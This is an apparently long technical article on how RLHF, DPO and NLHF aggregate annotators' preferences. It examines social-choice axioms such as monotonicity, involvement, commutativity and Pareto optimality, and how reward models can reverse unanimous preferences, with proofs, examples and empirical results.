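Voting theorists had known of this defect in maximal lotteries since the 1980s, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) noted it for the idealised form of NLHF, which has no penalty. Holliday and colleagues proved that with the penalty, NLHF is monotonic on all profiles if and only if $\tau$ is at least 3/8. If every annotator ranks all the responses, a $\tau$ of 1/8 is enough. They checked this and their other proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

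Both thresholds come from one formula for how *y* fares relative to *x*:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\exp\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big[m(y,x) + \sum_{z \neq x,y}\pi(z)\big(m(x,y)+m(y,z)-m(x,z)\big)\Big]\right).$$

Moving *x* above *y* changes the probabilities $\pi(z)$ on the right, which can hurt *x*. If they stayed fixed, the move could only help *x*. The sum of three margins in the inner brackets limits how much these changes can hurt *x*. That sum reaches 3 only if everyone who compares *x* with *y* prefers *x*, everyone who compares *y* with *z* prefers *y*, and everyone who compares *z* with *x* prefers *z*. No single person's ranking can contain such a cycle, so with complete rankings the sum never exceeds 1. Dividing these two maxima by 8 gives the thresholds. The stricter threshold applies to ordinary preference data, in which each annotator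 compares only a few pairs.

The original NLHF experiments tried $\tau$ at 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005, and reported results for 0.008, about a sixteenth of even the lenient threshold. Raising $\tau$ limits how far annotators' preferences can shift the model. With two responses and $\tau = 1/8$, a unanimous preference multiplies the odds of the preferred response by at most $e^4$, or about 55. At $\tau = 3/8$ the limit is less than 4. Real reference models often make one response many millions of times more likely than another, so annotators would have little effect on a model trained at these settings.

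A violation doesn't require a cycle. The proof for complete rankings uses a profile in which nearly everyone ranks *x* over *y* over *z*, and a reference model that gives such high probability to *z* that *x* and *z* end up with about half the probability each. The response *y* is rare, but *x* does well against it and *z* does badly. If the few dissenters move *x* above *y*, *y* becomes even rarer, and *x* loses part of its advantage over *z*.

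The effect also occurs with real annotators. In one CoVal profile, with Qwen2.5 as the reference model and $\tau = 0.01$, a response's probability drops from 59% to 45% when a single annotator moves it up. In another, with a uniform reference model, the probability drops from 73% to 53%.

### One more annotator

Monotonicity applies when people change their minds, but developers more often collect judgments from more people. Voting theory has two axioms for this case. *Positive involvement* requires that adding an annotator who ranks *x* first never make *x* less likely. *Negative involvement* requires that adding an annotator who ranks *x* last never make *x* more likely.

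DPO violates both, for every $\beta$. Holliday and colleagues prove this with an example starting with three annotators, who rank *a*, *c*, *b*; *c*, *a*, *b*; and *c*, *b*, *a*. If we set the strength of *b* at 1, the fitted strength of *a* is about 3.14 and that of *c* is about 9.88. When a fourth annotator ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, the strengths of *a* and *c* both fall to 3, with *b* still set at 1.

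The newcomer prefers *a* to *b*, which improves *a*'s record against *b* from 2–1 to 3–1, yet the strength of *a* relative to *b* drops from 3.14 to 3. This happens because the newcomer also prefers *b* to *c*, the strongest response, which *b* had never beaten before. That win raises *b*'s fitted strength relative to every other response, including *a*.

Whether this matters depends on the reference model. If it is uniform and $\beta = 0.1$, the newcomer raises the probability of *a* from about 0.001% to 50%, because *c* was the main obstacle. But the reference model might practically rule out *c* and make *b* 75,000 times as likely as *a*, a modest ratio by the standards of CoVal. Then only the comparison between *a* and *b* matters, and the newcomer lowers the probability of *a* from 56% to 44%.

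That fits what Holliday and colleagues found in the data. With a uniform reference model, DPO's involvement violations in CoVal were negligible. With real base models some were huge:

| Change to the profile | Method | Reference model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an annotator who ranks the response first | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Mistral Nemo | 87% | 27% |
| Add an annotator who ranks it last | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Qwen2.5 | 7% | 99.9% |
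| Add an annotator who ranks it first | NLHF, $\tau = 0.01$ | uniform | 23% | 4% |
| Add an annotator who ranks it last | NLHF, $\tau = 0.01$ | uniform | 4% | 21% |

The last two rows show that NLHF can fail even without a lopsided reference model. It violates both axioms for every $\tau$, so here increasing the penalty never achieves full compliance. This is less surprising than DPO's failure, since many rules that elect Condorcet winners have the same problem. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves an impossibility result about this conflict for ordinary voting methods.

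Proportional Borda satisfies both axioms. With $m$ responses, an annotator who ranks *x* first gives it $m-1$ points and every other response at most $m-2$, so *x* gains on all of them. This proof assumes that $\eta$, the weight on each point, stays the same when the annotator joins. In offline IPO, $\eta$ shrinks as the number of annotators grows, so the result depends on the *average* lead of *x* over a rival. A new annotator who ranks *x* first can still make it less likely by giving it a smaller lead over its main rival than the other annotators did. Holliday and colleagues describe a variant, Borda-IPO, that holds $\eta$ fixed and requires only one extra pass over the data to count the scores.

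### The order of training stages

Developers often train in several stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. A method is *commutative* if swapping two stages leaves the final model unchanged. Holliday and colleagues borrow this axiom from the theory of rational belief, where someone who learns two facts should end up with the same beliefs after learning them in either order.

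DPO is commutative. Each stage multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that depends only on that stage's data, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. (Splitting training into stages can still matter. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, one stage multiplies the odds of *b* over *a* by 21. Running the same data through a second stage multiplies them by 21 again, to about 450 in all, although nobody has expressed a new opinion.)

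NLHF has no such fixed factor, because a response's score depends on which other responses the model tends to produce. For example, suppose a model starts out uniform over *a*, *b* and *c* and is trained in two stages. One stage uses three annotators whose rankings form a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. The other uses a single annotator who ranks *a*, *b*, *c*. If the cycle comes first, it has no effect, because every response wins as often as it loses against a uniform model. The single annotator then shifts the model towards *a*. If the single annotator comes first, the model already favours *a* when the cycle stage begins. The cycle then has an effect, because *c* beats *a* and the model now produces *a* more often.

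With real profiles, the order of the stages can completely change which response NLHF favors. Holliday and colleagues split the annotators for one CoVal prompt into two groups and applied NLHF's formula to one group and then the other, starting from Mistral Nemo with $\tau = 0.01$. One order put practically all the probability on one response, and the reverse order put it on a different one. The same can happen from a uniform start. The order of the stages is therefore a substantive decision, though developers who use NLHF this way probably don't intend it as one.

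The formal results so far come to this:

| | Monotonicity | Involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | yes |
| NLHF | only if $\tau \ge 3/8$ (1/8 for complete rankings) | no | no |
| Proportional Borda, fixed $\eta$ | yes | yes | yes |

### How often it happens

Holliday and colleagues measured how often violations occur by running the formulas on the CoVal profiles with three base models: Mistral Nemo, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They counted only violations that shift a response's probability by at least 0.01.

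They also had to choose a denominator. In most profiles no single annotator can change anything, because the reference model or a large majority has already settled the outcome. A method can't fail these tests where nobody has any influence, and it would be "hardly reassuring" if violations were rare only for that reason. So they restrict the count to *sensitive* profiles, those in which one annotator's change shifts some probability by at least 0.01. Depending on the model and settings, between 13 and 332 profiles qualify. These are the shares of sensitive profiles with a violation:

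| | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, $\tau = 0.01$, monotonicity | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
| NLHF, $\tau = 0.01$, involvement | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| NLHF, $\tau = 0.0005$, involvement | 36 of 201 (17.9%) | 29 of 190 (15.3%) | 29 of 195 (14.9%) |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$, involvement | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |
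| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$, involvement | 18 of 85 (21.2%) | 15 of 68 (22.1%) | 12 of 67 (17.9%) |

The filter is reasonable, but it makes the percentages look alarming. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO violates involvement in between 1.2% and 1.7% of all the profiles to which its formula applies. At $\tau = 0.01$, NLHF violates monotonicity in between 0.4% and 1% of all profiles. A profile counts if any one of its roughly 17 annotators can produce a violation, so the chance that a particular annotator does so is lower still.

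Increasing the penalty reduces NLHF's violations sooner than the theorem guarantees. No monotonicity violation of this size remains at $\tau = 0.05$, well below 1/8, and the involvement violations are also gone at 0.1. DPO's violations instead peak at intermediate values of $\beta$. When $\beta$ is tiny, the annotators' preferences far outweigh the reference model, so the Borda winner gets nearly all the probability, and adding an annotator who ranks it first can't displace it. When $\beta$ is large, the annotators barely change the model. Violations arise when the annotators and the reference model have similar influence, as they do at the default $\beta$ of 0.1.

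The typical violation changes a probability by 0.05 to 0.1, which is a large effect for one person to have, and some of DPO's violations are far larger. Every type of violation still occurred when Holliday and colleagues flattened the reference probabilities, though some became smaller, so the extreme confidence of base models is not the only cause.

At $\tau = 0.01$, NLHF violates commutativity on 18% to 21% of *all* profiles, with no filter. This is a lower bound because the researchers checked only some of the ways to split the annotators into two groups, as there are too many to check them all. Among the affected profiles, the median violation moves at least 35% of the total probability from some responses to others.

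These numbers come from formulas, so Holliday and colleagues also tested whether trained models would show the same violations. When they trained with DPO on one profile at a time, 65 of the 67 involvement violations that the formula predicted appeared, though the rates may not carry over to models trained on many prompts at once. With Nash-MD, the training algorithm for NLHF, monotonicity and involvement violations were infrequent and mostly small. Large commutativity violations occurred in at least a third of the cases where the theory predicted them, but the theory predicted their size poorly, partly because errors in the first stage grew in the second.

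CoVal also has only four responses per prompt, which probably makes NLHF look more monotonic than it would with more responses. Cycles are a main source of NLHF's monotonicity violations, and they become more common as the number of responses grows. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites earlier simulations in which elections with 15 voters had a Condorcet winner 98% of the time with three alternatives, but only 59% with 50.

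### When groups agree and then merge

Consistency extends the question from adding one annotator to pooling groups of annotators. Whether a method satisfies it depends on what counts as the same result. If the March and April annotators lead to exactly the same rewards, those rewards maximise the likelihood of each dataset and therefore of the two combined, so DPO satisfies consistency in this case.

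Noothigattu and colleagues examine a stricter version called separability. If separate fits to two groups' data both put *a* above *c*, the fit to the merged data must too, even if the groups agree on nothing else. The Bradley-Terry fit violates this requirement. In their example, *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4 in each group. In the first group, *c* also beats *b* by 100 to 1, and in the second, *b* beats *a* by 100 to 1. Each separate fit makes *a* one and a half times as strong as *c*. In the merged data, *a* still leads *c* by 12 to 8, but the fit must also account for the lopsided wins of *c* over *b* and *b* over *a*, and it makes *c* about 49 times as strong as *a*.

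Noothigattu and colleagues find this behaviour sensible, and it's hard to disagree, since two landslides are better evidence than one narrow win. But the example works only because some pairs have 101 comparisons, another has ten, and some have none. If each group compares every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the same as the Borda order, which depends only on total wins, so the problem can't arise. It can still arise for developers who collect data in batches with different pairs in each.

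The main argument for maximal lotteries is their consistency. Brandl and colleagues start from two axioms. *Population-consistency* requires that if two groups would both accept a certain lottery, the merged group accept it too. *Composition-consistency* requires that adding near-duplicates of one response not change the probability of the others, and that the near-duplicates divide their probability in the same proportions as if they were the only responses. Given some mild background conditions, no rule that picks winners without using probabilities satisfies both axioms. Borda's rule, for instance, satisfies only population-consistency. Once lotteries are allowed, the maximal lottery rule is the only one that satisfies both.

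Maximal lotteries don't satisfy the stronger, more usual form of consistency, under which the merged group may accept *only* what both groups accepted. If two groups with exactly opposite preferences merge, every margin is zero, so every lottery becomes maximal. This failure can happen only in a tie, and never with an odd number of annotators. The theorem's original proof described a population by fractions instead of counting people. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the theorem to finite numbers of voters and confirmed that both axioms are necessary. The uniqueness result requires an infinite supply of possible alternatives. With a finite supply, a few other rules can also satisfy the axioms, although the lotteries they choose are still approximately maximal.

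Some supporters of NLHF have treated this theorem as an argument for the method. Holliday and colleagues reply that the theorem's axioms are "not clearly more compelling than monotonicity", which arguably captures part of what alignment to human preferences means. If maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both axioms, and they violate monotonicity, then no rule can satisfy all three. Anyone who finds the theorem persuasive therefore has to accept that more support can make a response less likely. Keeping monotonicity would require giving up either the merging of groups or the fair treatment of near-duplicates, which language models produce all the time.

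The theorem also doesn't quite apply to NLHF as people use it. With a uniform reference model and any positive $\tau$, NLHF is not a maximal lottery, so by the same uniqueness result it must violate at least one of the two axioms. It nearly satisfies both when $\tau$ is small, which is also when it violates monotonicity most.

### A rare nuisance or a wrong principle?

*Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) distinguishes two ways to interpret a violation, as a matter of frequency or of principle. If frequency is what matters, monotonicity violations in NLHF are a fairly minor concern, at least with four responses, and involvement violations in DPO are a somewhat greater one. Commutativity violations are a practical problem on either view, because the method's outcome depends on the schedule for about one profile in five.

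The other interpretation depends on where each violation comes from. DPO breaks positive involvement because it uses the newcomer's opinion about *b* and *c* as evidence about *b* and *a*. That would be correct in chess, where a weak player's win over a grandmaster should raise our estimate of that player's chances against everyone. The Bradley-Terry model was made for measurements of this kind. But the newcomer was stating a preference, not taking a measurement. They said outright that *a* is better than *b*, and the fit used another part of their ballot to move the two the opposite way. When annotators disagree about values, this looks like a mistake of principle, and it would still look like one even if CoVal contained no examples of it.

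NLHF's violations are easier to defend because they come from comparing each response with those the model actually produces. This comparison is also why NLHF follows majorities and gives little weight to responses that rarely appear, so removing the violations would mean losing at least some of these properties. Proportional Borda with a fixed $\eta$ passes all three tests in this section, but it can favor another response over one that most annotators rank first.

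## Can a trained reward model reverse a unanimous preference?

Yes, a Bradley-Terry fit can give the lower reward to a response that every annotator prefers. Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen when the model computes every reward from the text with one shared set of weights, as real reward models do. Training such a model can't change one reward without changing others. The fit does respect unanimous preferences if every response has its own free reward and annotators compare all pairs equally often.

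### Rewards as weighted sums

Ge and colleagues call their setting *linear social choice*. Each response is a list of numbers, its *features*, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_d x_d.$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ but not the features. One way to build such a reward model is to remove the last layer of a trained language model, use the outputs of the layer below as features, and fit a new last layer to the comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes preferences of this linear form as a standard assumption in theoretical work on RLHF.

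The restriction rules out most rankings. Suppose the only feature is length, and three responses have 100, 200 and 300 words. A weighted sum can rank them from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, but no weight puts the middle one first. With two features and six responses, each of the 15 pairs changes order along one line through the origin in the plane of possible weights. These lines cut the plane into at most 30 wedges. The ranking is constant within each wedge, so at most 30 of the 720 rankings are possible.

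A weighted sum of more features can produce more rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri and colleagues prove that it can produce every ranking if the responses outnumber the features by at most one and don't line up in some special way. Training sets usually contain far more responses than features.

Ge and colleagues make two allowances for the limited set of rankings the model can produce. They assume that each annotator also judges by a weighted sum of the features, so the model could reproduce any individual's ranking. They also require pairwise majority consistency only when some choice of weights produces the majority's ranking. Pareto optimality needs no such exception, because any one annotator's weights produce a ranking that agrees with every unanimous preference.

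Even so, the standard way of fitting a reward model fails both axioms. Training minimises a total loss, which grows by $\ell(r(y)-r(x))$ each time an annotator prefers $x$ to $y$, where $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ for Bradley-Terry. The theorem covers any loss that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, provided that some reward gap gives a lower loss than a tie. (A loss is convex if its slope never falls as $z$ grows.) For each such loss, some profile makes the trained reward violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The hinge and exponential losses also meet these conditions, so switching to one of them doesn't avoid the failure.

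### A worked reversal

This example uses three responses unrelated to those in the running example. Each has two features, with *a* at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1) and *c* at (0, 0). Two thirds of the annotators rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other third rank them *c*, *b*, *a*.

Every pair splits two to one. If each pair could have its own reward gap, the best gap would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for all of them. But the gap between *a* and *c* is the sum of the other two gaps, so the fit has to compromise. It spaces the responses evenly, with *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* by the same amount $t$, where

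$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2t}} = \frac{4}{3}.$$

The solution is $t \approx 0.468$. The gap between *a* and *b* is $\theta_1$, and the gap between *b* and *c* is $\theta_1+\theta_2$, so even spacing requires $\theta_2 = 0$. The fitted weights are about (0.468, 0), so the second feature has no effect on the reward, however much the annotators care about it.

We now add a near-copy of each response. The copies *a′*, *b′* and *c′* each have slightly less of the first feature than the originals, and *c′* also has slightly more of the second. The copy *c′* is at $(-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$ for small positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, it is at (−0.1, 0.05).

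The larger group judges by the weights (1, 3) and the smaller group by (−1, 0). The larger group ranks the responses *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c*, and the smaller group ranks them *c′*, *c*, *b′*, *b*, *a′*, *a*. Everyone prefers *c′* to *c*, the larger group because *c′* has more of the second feature and the smaller group because it has less of the first.

Fitting Bradley-Terry to all 15 pairs gives weights of about (0.42, 0.09) and these rewards:

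| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
| *a′* | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| *b′* | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 |
| *c′* | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |

The model ranks *c* above *c′*, though every annotator prefers *c′*. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, since it doesn't return the larger group's ranking. The weights (1, 3) would have produced that ranking and satisfied both axioms, so the failure comes from the loss function rather than a lack of suitable weights.

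The general proof shrinks $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ each copy coincides with its original, and the loss is four times the loss for the original three responses plus a constant, so the best weights are the same as before. For small $\varepsilon$ the best weights stay close to those values, so *c′* gets a reward of roughly $-0.468\,\varepsilon$, below *c*'s reward of 0.

The published proof contains a minor error. It takes $\delta$ below 1 and gives the larger group the weights (1, 1), which would put *c′* at $-(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, below *c*, so the group would not have the ranking the proof assigns to it. Weights of $(1, k)$ with $k\delta > 1$ fix the problem, and the rest of the argument still holds because the loss depends only on the rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues also note that the proof has a correctable error in a weight vector.

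The reversal is narrow, since the fitted model predicts that *c′* beats *c* 49% of the time, when in fact *c′* always wins. But training the language model on these rewards widens the gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially gave both responses equally often would end up giving *c* almost one and a half times as often as *c′*. Although the two responses have similar features, they could still differ in a way that people care about.

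### Disagreement works like a budget

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an even smaller case with only one annotator. Suppose the annotator judges by the weights (0.5, 1), and the responses are *x* at (1, 0), *y* at (0, 0) and *z* at (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator's ranking is *x*, *z*, *y*. If the weights can grow without limit, training can fit this ranking, because multiplying the annotator's own weights by a large number makes every gap between scores large and brings the loss close to zero.

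If the weight vector must have length 1, the best choice is about (1.00, 0.06), which ranks *z* below *y* and so contradicts the only annotator. Two of the three comparisons involve *x*, which is far from the others along the first feature, so weight on that feature greatly reduces the loss. *y* and *z* are very close together, so ranking them correctly would reduce the loss very little. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit as a finite budget, most of which goes to directions that occur often in the data or that separate responses by a long distance.

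Standard training may not set an explicit limit on the weights, but disagreement among annotators has a similar effect. A larger reward gap between two responses always reduces the loss when all annotators agree, but if they split two to one, widening the gap beyond 0.69 increases the loss. If the annotators disagree along every direction in the feature space, no weight can keep growing without eventually increasing the loss.

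In the example with six responses, 12 of the 15 pairs are between different clusters, at distances of 0.9 or more, while *c* and *c′* are only 0.11 apart. To rank *c′* above *c*, the second weight would have to be more than twice the first. The reward gap between *b* and *c* would then be more than three times the gap between *a* and *b*, even though the annotators split two to one on both pairs. This would worsen the fit on the 12 pairs between clusters more than it would improve the fit on *c* and *c′*.

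Halpern and colleagues draw a similar contrast with free rewards. The reward model has to fit both the order of each compared pair and the size of the gap between their rewards. The fit can adjust the relevant gaps without changing unrelated comparisons when rewards are free, but not when they depend on shared weights. With shared weights, a unanimous pair can lie along a direction that matters little to the overall fit.

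### Do larger models or better data help?

Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can fail even when the reward is more complex than a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy kept the annotators linear but allowed the reward to be a polynomial in the features. For any fixed degree, both properties can still fail, even with two features and three annotators.

The construction is easier to picture if the features measure two good qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two annotators care only about helpfulness and one cares only about harmlessness. Across most of the responses, a gain in helpfulness comes with a larger drop in harmlessness. A reward that *falls* as either quality rises then puts these responses in the order the majority wants, because the drop in harmlessness raises the reward by more than the gain in helpfulness lowers it. With enough responses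 in the data, no other polynomial of the same degree fits as well. If the data also contain a pair in which one response is slightly better on both qualities, the trained reward ranks that response lower, even though all three annotators prefer it.

For a polynomial of degree $d$, this construction needs $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. The number of responses needed then grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width.

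These theorems show that for any given model size, there is a dataset on which a model of that size fails. A larger model might handle the same dataset without failing. In the extreme case, a model large enough to give each training response its own reward would be back in the unrestricted setting. But a reward model is meant to score new responses, and nothing in particular would make this model's rewards for those match unanimous preferences.

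Changing the data works better, at least in an ideal case. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality when the comparisons all have the same length and cover every direction in the feature space evenly, as long as at least two annotators have different directions of preference. The guarantee covers every possible comparison in that space, including those missing from the training data.

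The proof uses the fact that, with such even data and for weights of a given length, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and that annotator's own. If the model reverses a direction that everyone likes, one can turn its weights towards that direction, keeping their length the same, so that they form a smaller angle with every annotator's weights. This lowers each annotator's contribution to the loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

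Spreading the directions of the differences in features evenly is not enough on its own. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in which the directions are uniform but the lengths vary, and GPT-6 completed the proof. Developers can fix the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder because it may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

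Pairwise majority consistency still fails with uniform data, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of annotators share one direction of preference and 49% share another, the axiom requires the model to follow the first group completely. If the split shifted by two percentage points, the model would have to follow the second group instead. A compromise between the two directions seems at least as reasonable, and the ordinary loss tends to produce a compromise.

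### Repairs and their costs

Ge and colleagues first tried changing the information used in the loss. Their majority-based version penalizes the model for contradicting the majority on a pair, regardless of the majority's size. This ensures pairwise majority consistency. If some weights produce the majority's ranking, scaling them up brings the loss to its minimum, while any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, which increases the loss.

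No linear rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. The proof uses nine responses, each with four features. Eight of them have a single nonzero feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the ninth, *c\**, has a value of 1/5 for every feature. A majority prefers *c\** to each of the others, but no weighted sum of the features can rank it first. One of the other eight always has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, while the reward of *c\** is one fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four fifths of that.

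The rule must therefore rank some response above *c\**. That is acceptable if at least one annotator agrees, but whether anyone does can't be determined from the majorities alone. For each of the eight responses, Ge and colleagues construct five annotators who produce the same majorities and who all prefer *c\** to that response. So whichever response the rule ranks above *c\**, there is a profile in which every annotator disagrees. In ordinary elections, where every ranking is available, Copeland's rule also uses only majorities but satisfies Pareto optimality.

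The proposed solution is a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, which fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a response first if most annotators do, and the winner stays the winner if an annotator moves it up in their ranking.

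These guarantees have several costs:

- The rule solves a series of small optimisation problems, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses. For 2,000 responses it could need about two million.
- It relies on there being weights that respect every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues ensure this by assuming that annotators judge by weighted sums of the features. If the assumption fails, the rule may find no response for even the first place.
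- It breaks consistency, in the sense of pooling groups.
- It settles the order of the rewards but leaves the gaps between them largely open, and in RLHF the gaps determine how strongly the language model favours one response over another.

Other voting rules have similar problems. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. When Ge and colleagues restricted it to the available rankings, it still satisfied consistency but not Pareto optimality, and forcing it to respect unanimous preferences made it violate consistency.

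Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the six-response counterexample with 60% of annotators in the larger group. The simulation kept that group's weights at (1, 1) and set $\delta$ to 2, which also avoids the slip in the original proof. With 2,000 noisy comparisons per pair, Bradley-Terry violated both axioms in all 30 runs, and leximax Copeland subject to PO violated neither in any. Bradley-Terry did worse with more data, because small samples sometimes produced the right order by luck. But both methods put *a* first and left the less satisfied group equally badly off. The violation occurs near the bottom of the ranking, so it doesn't affect anyone who receives only the top response.

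### Adding slack to the rewards

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that suitable weights exist. They add a separate correction, which they call slack, to each response's weighted sum, and look for the smallest total slack that makes the rewards satisfy the axioms. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method breaks it by discarding some of them, but never a unanimous one. A solution always exists, and one linear program finds it. The total slack also measures how far the annotators' preferences are from any that the features can express.

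Slack exists only for responses in the training data, so a new response gets its reward from the weights alone, and those weights can be poor. In one example with a single annotator and four responses, the weights that need the least slack reverse four of the six pairs, although other weights would reverse only two. The researchers therefore added a second penalty for each comparison that the weights alone get wrong.

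They tested this version on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of public debate. In the main test they sampled 500 of the 2,710 rankings exercises, which gave 2,000 statements, and turned each statement into 768 features with a standard text-embedding model. They then counted how many of the preferences held by all five people, or by a majority, the fitted weights reversed. Further tests compressed the features to smaller numbers:

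| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, slack method | All pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | All pairs reversed, slack method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 25.7% | 23.5% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The headline result is a drop in violations from 17.51% to 1.39%, a reduction of 16.12 percentage points, or more than nine tenths. The slack method's advantage is smaller with the compressed features, and Bradley-Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences in the three compressed settings in the table. The slack method still did better overall because it reversed fewer majority preferences, which are more common.

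The large advantage at 768 features needs some caution, because the researchers counted violations on the same comparisons they had used for fitting. Five hundred rankings of four statements contain 1,500 independent reward differences, so the method had about one adjustable weight for every two differences. A close fit is then weak evidence about new statements. The Bradley-Terry fit may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers stopped its optimiser after at most 100 steps and kept each of its weights between −1 and 1, which is the kind of explicit budget that Hollender and Kraiczy identify as a cause of reversals. The slack method had the same bounds, but they would have constrained it much less because it needed only tiny reward gaps.

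The Bradley-Terry column alone shows that reversals also happen with real preferences and ordinary text features. They affected 2% of unanimous pairs in the best case and 8% with 150 features.

### Does the result apply to real reward models?

Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, because developers often train the features along with the last layer. None of the theorems covers that situation, since even the neural networks in Hollender and Kraiczy's proof take frozen features as input. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Training the features might remove many reversals by moving apart responses that the original features placed close together, but the same weights would still have to fit many comparisons at once, which is the underlying cause.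 *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) examines the wider conflict between what features can represent and what axioms require.

A second, familiar doubt is that large groups are rarely unanimous. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of preferring the better response, a group of five will all prefer it 59% of the time, a group of 17 only 17% of the time, and a group of 100 almost never. The rates Nasipuri and colleagues report imply that groups in the deliberation data were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs, but each group had only five people.

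The same mechanism can also reverse a preference that is nearly unanimous. In the worked example, the fit put *c* above *c′* even though every annotator preferred *c′*. If 5% of them had preferred *c*, the evidence for *c′* would have been weaker and the reversal would have remained. A theorem about unanimous preferences is easier to state, and nobody can defend the reversal by pointing to a dissenting minority. But developers with large groups of annotators have reason to worry about a 95% majority being overruled, even if they never see a unanimous one.

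Hollender and Kraiczy propose treating a few written principles as the voters, which makes unanimity common again. The counterexamples need only two such voters, one with more weight than the other.

The linear assumption may also suit principles better than people. It requires each voter to correspond to a direction in the feature space, so that moving in that direction makes a response better by that voter's standard. The *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that language models represent some high-level concepts approximately as directions, gives this some support. It is plausible that a single direction captures toxicity, but much less plausible that one captures everything a person values in a response.

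This defence depends on how developers collect the comparisons. If they record a separate verdict for each principle, the principles are the voters, and the theorems apply to them. If a human or an AI labeller weighs all the principles together and returns one overall verdict, most of the aggregation happens before training begins, and the data no longer show where the principles agreed. Developers who keep the verdicts separate can also check for the problem by listing the pairs on which every principle agrees and counting how many the reward model gets backwards.

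## How much does each annotator, group or near-duplicate response count?

Standard training gives every label equal weight, so an annotator who labels more pairs has more influence. The preferences of a large minority can be almost absent from the trained model's output, and adding a few paraphrases of one response can change which of the other responses ranks first.

### Equal labels, unequal people

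A reward model's loss doesn't use annotators' names, so swapping the names on two labels changes nothing. If everyone ranks every response, this is anonymity. But real annotators don't all label the same amount. Suppose ten people label pairs that each contain a short answer and a detailed one. Three work full-time, prefer detailed answers and label 100 pairs each, while the other seven work part-time, prefer short answers and label 20 pairs each.

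Detailed answers win 300 comparisons to 140, though seven of the ten annotators prefer short ones. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives detailed answers about 2,000 times as often as short ones. If one full-timer and one part-timer swap opinions, the annotators are still split three to seven, but the labels tie at 220 each. Anonymity would require the training method to produce the same model in both cases.

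The obvious fix is to divide each label's weight by the number of labels its annotator gave. Short answers then lead by 7 to 3, and the trained model gives them about 4,800 times as often. The fix doesn't always matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates averages over 44 cases twice, once weighting each pair equally and once weighting each annotator equally, and the results differ by less than one point in every category. Workload distorts the outcome only when it correlates with opinion, for instance if most full-time annotators come from one country.

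More consistent annotators also have more influence. If two people with opposite tastes label 100 pairs each, and one always picks their preferred style while the other does so 75 times, the first person's style wins by 125 to 75. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists consistency among the ways annotators differ, along with expertise, attention and values. Relying more on consistent annotators would make sense if they all shared the same values, but when their values differ, it just gives more weight to the values of whoever is more decisive.

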